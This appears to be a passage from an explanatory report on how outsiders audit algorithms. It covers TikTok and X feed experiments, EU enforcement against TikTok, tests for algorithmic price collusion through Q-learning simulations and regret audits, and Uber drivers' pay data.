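In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can remove a topic from their TikTok feeds. The researchers ran sock puppet accounts in the phone app on simulated Android devices. They also worked out how the app reports viewing to TikTok's servers, which let them copy one account's viewing history to several new accounts. The copies received about as many videos on the topic as the original. The researchers could then treat identical accounts differently and compare the results.

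Each experiment began with an account that searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. In a first test, the researchers copied a cooking account and ran each copy for another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it and 16% for copies that skipped it. For copies that marked every cooking video "Not Interested", the share was 4.75%, statistically indistinguishable from the share for accounts with no history.

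They then ran five experiments on each topic. Skipping videos and pressing "Not Interested" both made the topic appear less often, and in five of the 15 experiments skipping worked about as well as the button. In the last stage, some copies went back to watching the topic while their twins kept rejecting it. The researchers recorded a "relapse" if the copy that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

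| Topic | Share of feed with no interest shown | Share after showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The relapsing accounts had stopped pressing "Not Interested" and started watching the topic again, so TikTok had a new reason to recommend it. In ten of the 15 experiments, the earlier taps still prevented a significant relapse. Kaplan and colleagues stress that real users are less consistent than bots and may get worse results.

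The bots watched each unwanted video before marking it "Not Interested", which gave TikTok conflicting signals, and the button had more influence than the watching. A system optimized only for watch time could behave the same way, because real people who press the button probably skip similar videos later, so a press would help predict watch time. The result therefore doesn't show that TikTok puts what people say they want ahead of the time they spend.

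A button that did nothing wouldn't have revealed the objective either. TikTok might ignore it because people keep watching the videos they reject, because those videos bring them back the next day, or because nobody connected the button to the model. Long-horizon optimization could favor responding to the button more than myopic optimization would, since annoyed users may leave. Researchers can learn from a failed control that it has little effect on the feed, but they need other evidence to learn why.

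Copied accounts would also suit the return-visit audit, because its dependent and independent groups could start with the same history. Kaplan and colleagues found a way to retrieve an account's next 200 recommendations without sending TikTok any new viewing signals, so auditors could inspect the feed without changing it. They used this method only to check that copying worked, and nobody has yet tried it on accounts with different patterns of return visits.

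### The Commission's case against addictive design

Unlike researchers, the European Commission (the EU's executive body) can demand internal documents and data from TikTok. It enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024.

On February 6, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommender. It alleges that TikTok didn't properly assess how these features could harm users, and that its screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (The Journal, *EU tells TikTok it needs to change 'addictive' design*).

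The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to formal questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts on subjects including behavioral addiction. A spokesman also said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app, according to a transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026). Like the rising use in the donated histories, this figure is weak evidence about how far ahead TikTok's system optimizes.

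The Commission also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app. Frequent opening is closely related to retention, which the 2021 document named as a measure to optimize. TikTok's staff could therefore have seen an increase in opening as a success when the Commission saw it as a warning. But the legal complaint is that TikTok failed to assess a risk, which could be true whether or not its recommender was trained to bring people back.

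### The "rabbit hole" findings

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it alleges that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more the feed recommends it, and that this can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials argued that such videos do harm through repetition.

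TikTok recognizes this risk in its risk report for 2025, where it uses the term "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026) analyzes the report in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which means it tries not to recommend a series of similar videos on certain themes. Isola points out that the report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows. TikTok cites removals of videos that break its rules as evidence that the remaining risk is only medium, but dispersion applies to videos that don't break them.

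According to Martin, the Commission considers dispersion ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "Not interested" stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues found that the button had a strong effect, but they measured it over a few hundred videos while bots rejected every example. The Commission may have tested for longer or with less persistent accounts. Outsiders can't determine why the results differ because the Commission keeps its specific test methods secret to stop platforms from preparing for them.

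TikTok itself has been able to measure what its safeguards do. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after receiving a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition and, if the comparison ran long enough, whether they affected retention.

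TikTok disputes the November findings, as Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports. Both sets of findings are preliminary. According to IT-Online, TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In March, Verfassungsblog (2026) noted that the Commission had so far published only a summary of the February findings.

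### Does the case need a planning horizon?

Part of the November case rests on inference from outside the system. The Commission analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Martin quotes an official who told journalists that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for a claim about what the feed shows, because investigators can count how many similar videos an account receives in a row and check whether the number falls after the user taps "Not interested".

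The claim that TikTok failed to assess the risk depends on evidence from inside the company. Investigators need TikTok's risk reports and internal documents to establish what its staff knew, measured and left out. Isola explains that the law requires platforms to consider how the design of their recommenders influences risks, and to adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. Neither requirement obliges the Commission to prove what the recommender maximizes, or over what period.

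The Commission's description of the mechanism fits a myopic system. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission found that the algorithm treats repeated watching or liking as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more of the same, as a ranker with γ = 0 would. As with extreme videos on YouTube, a longer horizon could either reduce or increase this repetition. It could reduce it if the 2021 document was right that repetition bores users, or increase it for users who keep coming back for sad videos.

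The objective matters more for the remedy. Martin reports that the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations more on what people say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch. This would change the recommender's inputs, but not necessarily what it maximizes. TikTok could ask people to list their interests and then use the lists to pick whichever videos would bring them back most often. The Commission could still judge the remedy by testing whether people who ask for fewer videos about dieting get fewer of them a month later.

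## X: outside audits compared with published ranking code

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, and in August 2026 it added its ranking weights. Several research teams had already audited the feed from the outside. Their conclusions can now be compared with the formula, although the published code doesn't always date from the same period as the audits.

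### A weighted sum of predictions

Twitter first released its code on March 31, 2023. The *For You* feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for each request. As in the leaked TikTok formula, machine-learning models predicted the user's responses to each post, and the system added up the weighted probabilities:

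score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. Responses such as tapping "not interested" had negative weights.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that Twitter had to publish these weights separately from the code because engineers adjust them often and store them elsewhere. Twitter didn't release the trained models or the user data, so outsiders couldn't calculate a real post's score for a real user.

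By August 2026, X had cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5, while a like still counted 0.5. Suppose the models make the following predictions about two posts, and we ignore all other responses:

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke | 20% | 1% | 0.235 | 0.150 |
| An argument | 5% | 2% | 0.295 | 0.125 |

The argument ranks first under the 2023 weights and the joke under the 2026 weights, although the user's chance of responding to each post is the same in both years. The order flips when the reply weight passes 7.5.

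The weight for reporting a post was −234 in August. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will do something, not a count of what others have done. Many people instead divided 234 by 0.5, the weight for a like, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. In the example, a 1-in-2,000 chance that the user reports the argument would take 0.117 off its score, leaving it near zero.

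### What each release left out

X has added to the public code in stages:

| Release | Main additions | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ranking code, with weights in a separate file | Trained models, user data |
| 2025 | Code that uses labels from Grok, X's language model | Weights in use, Grok's prompts, trained models |
| January 2026 | Code for a new ranking model, Phoenix | Weights in use, Phoenix's parameters |
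| May 2026 | A small trained version of Phoenix | Weights in use |
| August 2026 | Weights in use, rules for hiding posts | User data, the reasons for the weights |

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the 2025 version of X's published code, which has roughly 615,000 lines. They started from the code that assembles the visible feed and traced each decision back to its source. In 13 places, the trail ended at something X hadn't published. One of these was the set of 30 ranking weights, which all had a default value of 0.0 because X sets the real values while the system is running, so the defaults don't show what X rewards.

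They also found old code that the 2025 feed no longer used, including settings for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who only searched the files could have reported these filters as current.

The January 2026 release described a rebuilt system. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that readers could see that a block counted against a post and a reply counted in its favor, but not by how much. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) and said it didn't allow real auditing. In May, documentation from X (2026) listed 15 predicted responses, again without weights. Outsiders could run the whole process on their own computers with the small version of Phoenix, but they couldn't reproduce what X's users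 were seeing.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") that X added the working weights on August 13. According to JOPR, X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625.

The weights have kept changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* records the weight for "not interested" going from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in the latest release, a 29% increase in size. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, because multiplying every weight in the sum by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. The weight for a like rose by 42%, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" penalty became slightly weaker relative to likes. A predicted "not interested" canceled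 86 equally probable likes in August and 79 in the latest release.

### A myopic formula whose weights may not be

Every term in the sum is about how the user will respond to the post being scored. The formula has no term for whether they will open X tomorrow and no discount factor, so taken on its own it describes a system with γ = 0. Some responses have lasting effects. For example, if a user follows an author, that author's posts will compete for places in the user's feed for months. But the formula counts only the follow, not anything the user does later as a result.

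As at TikTok, the weights could still reflect long-term goals. Twitter's staff were interested in return visits. In a post on the blog of TensorFlow (2019), Google's machine-learning software, they wrote that ranking the timeline made people "more likely to come back to Twitter", but they didn't write that they had set any weights for this purpose.

X might have cut the reply weight to 5 because more people in a test group were still active three months later, or it might have made the cut within a week because arguments were upsetting advertisers. To know which, outsiders would need X's experiment records showing which measure decided the outcome and how long staff waited before reading it.

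The public code contains some of what such experiments need. JOPR describes a mechanism that can withhold a fixed share of posts from randomly chosen viewers, although the default share is zero. If X turned it on, staff could compare people who saw a certain kind of post with people who would have seen it had it not been withheld. The same code would work for comparing likes within the hour or visits a month later.

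The code is more informative about exploration. On TikTok, researchers couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar video was a deliberate experiment or just the app's best guess at what the user would like. X has an explicit rule that can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around 15th or 16th place in the feed. X evidently accepts slightly less immediate engagement for a later benefit, but it can test new posts without a long-term plan for the person reading the feed.

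### What users saw and what they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report an audit of Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected their data only a month before Twitter released the 2023 code, so they probably tested nearly the same system. Between February 11 and 27, 2023, they recruited 806 Americans from an online panel and simultaneously recorded each person's ranked feed and a chronological feed from the accounts that person followed. They also asked participants about the posts.

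The ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more posts attacking political opponents. Participants did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. Reordering posts by what people said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but it might also have reduced how many opposing views they saw.

A ranked feed built to match people's stated wishes should have done better than a simple chronological list. The result instead fits a system that rewards engagement, as the code later confirmed. It isn't direct evidence of the system's planning horizon, because the study didn't follow participants to find out whether disliked posts eventually drove them away.

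*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to find out which accounts gained from ranking. About 77% of the participants leaned left, so the researchers matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar people who leaned left. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared in 94 of these 376 people's chronological feeds and in 179 of their ranked feeds. The ranked feeds also showed about half as many different accounts as the chronological feeds (11,800 compared with 22,900).

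Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning ones, whichever party the participant supported. But this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. The analysis is observational, so attention from Musk may not have caused the extra visibility. Still, it suggests that a feed can favor one side without any rule about politics.

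### Turning the ranked feed on and off

To measure the feed's effect on opinions, researchers have to change what real people see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their views moved to the right on several current issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize. The experiment found no significant effect on which party people identified with or on how hostile they felt toward the other side.

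Switching in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts after ranking was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

A few weeks of ranking can therefore change what someone sees long afterward, even though the 2023 formula was based only on the user's response to each post. An outsider who noticed only the lasting change might mistake it for evidence of planning.

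### AI agents with the same behavior and different profiles

A platform may show older and younger people different feeds because of their age or because of what they click. In their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues separated the two causes by keeping AI agents' behavior fixed and changing only their profiles.

Each of the 14 personas had an age, a gender, a location, a level of education and one of nine political types, based on census data and surveys. The researchers put this description in a prompt for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that controlled the agents. They removed the deliberate randomness from its answers, so that two accounts with the same persona should respond to the same post in almost the same way.

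The researchers randomly split each persona's 80 accounts into four groups of 20. In one group, the profiles matched the persona. Each of the other three groups changed one detail: the birth date given at registration, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location of the IP address. The prompt stayed the same, so an account could be registered with a 70-year-old's birth date while the agent chose posts as the 25-year-old in its prompt would.

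This method keeps the agent's rule for responding the same, but its responses can still differ. If X shows the "older" account different posts on the first day, the agent will like different posts, and X will collect different data about it. A small initial difference could have grown by the end of the 24 days. The experiment measures the total effect of appearing older, including this feedback, and can't isolate how much weight X gives to age itself.

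Averaged over all personas, the changes to profiles had little effect. Appearing older raised the extra toxic content in the ranked feed by 0.8 percentage points, and appearing to live somewhere more urban lowered the extra polarizing content by 1.6 points, but neither effect was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 18 tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. X's feed probably responds to these details, in different directions for different kinds of user, but 20 accounts per group are too few to establish which personas are affected.

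The comparison of the ranked and chronological feeds gave clearer results:

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Relative change in ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% |

These are relative changes, so toxic posts went from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. The increase occurred entirely in the feeds of left-leaning accounts, which got 80% more toxic content in the ranked feed, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant change. Right-leaning posts gained in both groups' feeds.

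The agents' habits may explain part of this. Their instructions encouraged them to like a post, follow its author or read the replies at least once every five posts. If left-leaning agents tended to open the replies under posts that offended them, X could have counted this as interest. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that such habits may have affected how much the feed amplified each type of content. The comparison between profiles is less vulnerable to this problem, since all accounts with the same persona had the same habits.

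### What the code confirms and what it leaves open

The audits were right that the feed rewarded engagement, and the formula suggests how this could favor hostile posts. In 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, whether the reply was angry or friendly. But the code alone couldn't have shown that hostile posts would rank higher, because that depends on how often they draw replies and negative feedback, which the models learn to predict from user data.

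The code is less helpful on political bias. In the 2025 version, Grok can label each post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for its own statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no ranking or filtering step that used it. This fits Efstratiou and colleagues' finding that posting style and Musk's attention accounted for the gap in 2023. The ranking models could still have picked up a bias in training. Morosini and colleagues ran their audit between the 2023 and 2025 releases, so the code behind their results may never have been public. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

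Paid verification shows that published code can mislead without an audit. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from Twitter Blue subscribers by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Narayanan warned in his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this didn't mean two to four times the reach. If the lowest-scoring post in a feed has a score of 0.1, a subscriber's post that scores 0.02 won't appear even with a fourfold boost. Efstratiou and colleagues found that subscribers were no more visible than unverified accounts in February 2023, although Twitter might have introduced or changed the boost in the weeks between then and the code's release.

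Outsiders would have struggled to work out the weights on their own, because they can count a post's likes and replies but can't see what X's model, Phoenix, predicts for a particular viewer. If arguments had become rarer in the feed in 2026, an auditor couldn't have told whether X had cut the reply weight or Phoenix had become better at predicting who would reply. Now that X publishes changes to the weights, researchers could run the same set of AI agents before and after each change and measure its effect on the feed, as long as X didn't update Phoenix at the same time.

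The published formula also matters for how researchers design audit accounts. Narayanan observed that the 2023 formula didn't seem to use the time a person spends looking at a post. The August 2026 formula gives 0.004 points for each predicted second, so ten seconds add as much to a post's score as an 8% chance of a like. In the audit by Morosini and colleagues, an agent stayed on each post for as long as GPT-4o needed to process it. If an audit did this today, X might predict that its accounts would spend longer on posts like those GPT-4o processed slowly, and rank such posts higher for them.

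None of the audits could have detected a long planning horizon. The AI agents opened X eight times a day whatever it showed them, and the other two studies weren't designed to test whether the feed responded to people's return visits. Researchers could still use such agents for the return-visit audit, giving both groups the same personas and profiles.

X would be a good place to try this because its formula has no term for return visits. If the two groups of agents received different feeds, the most likely reason would be that Phoenix predicted different likes and replies for them. Such differences in predictions are the main source of false alarms in that audit. Unpublished parts of the system could also be responsible. Researchers could use the size of the difference between the feeds as a rough benchmark, and treat a similar difference on YouTube or TikTok as weak evidence of planning.

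## Pricing and pay systems: testing for more than short-run profit

Auditors of feeds have to guess how much a company values a click or a minute of viewing. A pricing system's reward is easier to measure because it is probably profit, which anyone who knows the seller's costs, prices and sales can calculate. A seller that keeps passing up immediate profit may be doing so for the sake of later profit. Economists and computer scientists have turned this idea into a formal test, mainly out of concern about *algorithmic collusion*, in which pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners.

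### Why high prices can require a long horizon

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $4 a unit, and each can charge $8, $9 or $10. Together they sell 20 units a day. At equal prices, each sells 10. A shop that is $1 cheaper than its rival sells 16, and one that is $2 cheaper sells 17. A shop's daily profit is then:

| Rival's price | Profit at $8 | Profit at $9 | Profit at $10 |
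|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $40 | $20 | $18 |
| $9 | $64 | $50 | $24 |
| $10 | $68 | $80 | $60 |

Two shops that each consider only the current day's profit end up charging $8 and earning $40 a day each, because at any higher price either could earn more that day by undercutting the other. If both charged $10, each would earn $60 a day, but either could earn $80 for one day by dropping to $9.

Now suppose the rival responds to a cut by charging $8 for two days before returning to $10. The best the first shop can do on those days is to charge $8 as well and earn $40. The cut gains $20 today and loses $20 on each of the next two days, so the shop does better by staying at $10 if

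20γ + 20γ² > 20

This holds when γ is above about 0.62, a horizon of less than three steps by the rule of thumb. At γ = 0, the shop always cuts its price, whatever its rival will do tomorrow.

### Programs that learned to retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn such behavior by trial and error. Two simulated sellers used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program saw both sellers' latest prices and chose its next price from a list of 15. For every combination of latest prices and next price, it kept an estimate, Q, of the discounted profit to come. After each round it updated the estimate it had just used:

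new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + γ × best Q available next round)

The learning rate α, which sets how quickly new experience replaces old, was 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor γ was 0.95, which gives a horizon of 20 rounds. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude.

The researchers measured the result as a *profit gain*, which is 0% if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn as much as a monopoly would. The average over 1,000 runs was 85%. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

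High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to discover a profitable price cut. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round and then let it set its own prices again. The other program cut its price in the next round, typically by about 13% when both had been charging one of the most common prices. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more than it gained from the cut.

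The high prices depended on the horizon. The profit gain shrank steadily as the researchers lowered γ, reaching 16% at γ = 0.35. Much of that 16% could come from rounding, because the list of 15 prices didn't include the exact competitive price, and charging the next price up would give a gain of about 12%. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't retaliate, also made only modest gains.

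However, the gain rose slightly again as γ fell from 0.35 toward 0, where theory predicts no gain. Calvano and colleagues suspect that changing γ also disrupted learning. They cite an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) in which myopic sellers with no memory restricted output even more than far-sighted ones, probably by mistake. An observer who saw only the high prices could have mistaken the myopic sellers for the better planners.

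Real companies might not wait for programs to learn this way. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that Q-learning takes too long to find collusive strategies for the timescale to be relevant to the firm's objective. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle at a middling setting, or about 19 months at one price a minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that learning was slow, but report that prices started rising much earlier.

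A temporary boom could give outsiders another sign of planning. If demand at the two shops doubled for one day, a shop that cut its price from $10 to $9 would gain $40, and the later retaliation would still cost it at most $40. Shops with any γ below 1 therefore couldn't hold the $10 price during the boom. Those with γ above about 0.79 could still hold $9, so they would charge less when demand was high, while myopic shops would charge $8 throughout. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs reproduced the price cycles predicted by collusion theory. Outsiders would have to check that customers weren't also more sensitive to prices during the boom, since that would lead myopic sellers to cut prices too.

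### The regret audit

Outsiders can't force a real seller to cut its price for a day or lower its γ. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that uses only the seller's own records. The audit estimates *calibrated regret*, the extra profit per round that the seller would have earned by consistently replacing one price with another, such as charging $9 every time it charged $10. The calculation keeps the rival's prices and the customers in each round the same.

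The regret calculation ignores retaliation, so regret should shrink toward zero for a seller that learns to maximize each round's profit. If a seller instead gives up immediate profit to avoid retaliation, its regret will persist for as long as it does so.

Suppose one of the two shops uses a pricing program and has 120 days of records. On 100 ordinary days, its rival charged $10. The program charged $10 on 90 of those days and $9 on the other 10. After each $9 day, both shops charged $8 for two days, which accounts for the remaining 20 days.

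The auditor starts by estimating what the shop would have sold at prices it didn't charge. On each ordinary day, the program had a 10% chance of choosing $9. When it did, the shop sold 16 units, so the auditor records 16 ÷ 0.1 = 160 for that day and 0 for every other ordinary day. Dividing by 0.1 makes up for how rarely the program chose $9, and the average across ordinary days is 16, the correct figure for daily sales at that price.

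The next step is to find the best replacement for each price. If the auditor had accurate estimates for all three prices, the results would be:

| Price charged | Days | Daily profit | Best replacement | Extra daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 90 | $60 | $9 | $20 |
| $9 | 10 | $80 | None | $0 |
| $8 | 20 | $40 | None | $0 |

The shop's regret is $15 a day (90 × $20 ÷ 120), compared with an average profit of about $58. If the shop and its rival both charged $8 every day, the shop would have no regret.

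The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs, so in the third step the auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest regret. Finally, the auditor adds a margin for statistical error, and the seller fails if the total exceeds a threshold.

Replacing prices one at a time matters when a seller has private information. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, where prices range from 0 to 1, a seller that can recognize customers who won't pay much charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would earn more, so a test that compares its profit only with that of a single price would find nothing wrong. But the seller would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

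Some learning methods evaluate a price by what a seller would earn after its rivals had reacted to it. Hartline and colleagues regard the additional outcomes that these methods allow as collusion. So the audit is meant to detect a seller that avoids price cuts because it predicts retaliation, even if that prediction is correct.

### What the audit needs and what it misses

The auditor needs every price the seller charged, how much it sold at each one, and the probabilities with which its program chose among prices. The public can't see most of this, but a regulator could require sellers to record it. The auditor doesn't need the program's code or the rivals' records.

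The first version of the audit required programs to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed this requirement by assuming the worst case for the seller, which is that an untried price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller tried. In the example, the shop tried only $8 on the retaliation days, so the auditor assumes it could have sold the same 10 units at $10. This raises the shop's calculated regret from $15 to $18.33.

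The audit may also need a lot of data. Suppose the auditor wants 95% certainty that the shop passes if its regret is at most $7.50 and fails if it is at least $15. About 9 million rounds would guarantee this, according to the formula in the 2025 paper. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the researchers acknowledge that the method best suits online markets with very frequent sales.

Costs are a more basic problem. The audit assumes that the seller's cost per unit stays the same and lies within a known range. The shop's regret at different assumed costs is:

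| Assumed cost | Regret per day |
|---|---|
| $4 (true cost) | $15 |
| $6 | $6 |
| $7 | $1.50 |
| $7.50 | $0.50 |

An auditor who considers a cost of $7.50 plausible would probably pass the shop, because $10 is a sensible price for a seller with that cost. Hartline and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. Two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With an example threshold of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor accepted costs that high. The researchers therefore recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in the market being audited.

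This simulation also shows that persistent regret isn't proof of planning. The programs had γ = 0.99 but no memory of past prices, so they couldn't retaliate. The researchers attribute the high prices to errors in the programs' estimates of future profit. More generally, a program that is bad at maximizing profit will fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues defend this on the grounds that good pricing algorithms are readily available, but an outsider still can't tell from a failed audit whether the seller planned ahead or made a mistake.

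A seller can also have regret because it plans ahead without colluding. A shop that charges little at first to win regular customers gives up immediate profit, and the audit would count this as regret. Missed profit suggests collusion if the seller would have earned it by charging less, and an introductory offer if it would have earned it by charging more.

High prices that competitors reach without an agreement are generally legal in the United States, which is partly why Hartline and colleagues propose a new standard. The Justice Department took a more conventional approach in its 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which makes software that helps landlords set rents. The department alleged that landlords shared confidential information through the software, which prosecutors can prove without showing how far ahead the software plans.

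### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The study behind it used public price data from a German government unit that monitors fuel prices (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). The data didn't identify which stations used the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*) inferred this from sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

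Stations that adopted the software may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their profits. To deal with this, the researchers used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters. If a brand adopts the software across the country, a particular station may get it for reasons unrelated to local competition. This works only if nothing else the brand changed at the same time affected profits.

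In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same co-authors found that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, and rose by 28% if both did.

If the software had raised margins only by predicting drivers' demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The result is more consistent with weaker competition between programs. It doesn't establish that the programs learned to retaliate, since they could have arrived at high prices by mistake, as in the simulations. The regret audit can't settle this with public data, because it needs each station's sales.

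Even if the stations did retaliate, their horizon could be very short. In the two-shop example, the necessary γ was 0.62 per step, but a step could be an hour or a day. If a competitor responds to a price cut within the hour, the cut can be unprofitable even for a program that counts only today's profit.

### Uber drivers' own records

Uber sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. In Britain, it used to keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. Early in 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, which sets fares and pay separately for each trip. Uber doesn't show drivers the fare and forbids them to ask passengers about it.

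In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the change using 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers authorized Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, to request their data from Uber under data-protection law. Each response contained 40 to 45 files from Uber's internal systems. The files had no trip IDs, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time. They couldn't calculate Uber's share for the year before dynamic pricing, because the field that had contained the passenger's fare temporarily recorded something else.

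They compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after, adjusting pay for inflation:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |

These figures don't deduct fuel, insurance or other costs. Hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work but by 3% if it doesn't, so most of the decline came from longer waits. Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more.

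Uber's average share remained 25%, as the company had said. But its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half the fare. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, which can make its share of total fares higher than its average share per trip. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

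Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 per hour of driving in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. They don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation, so the real increase was probably smaller.

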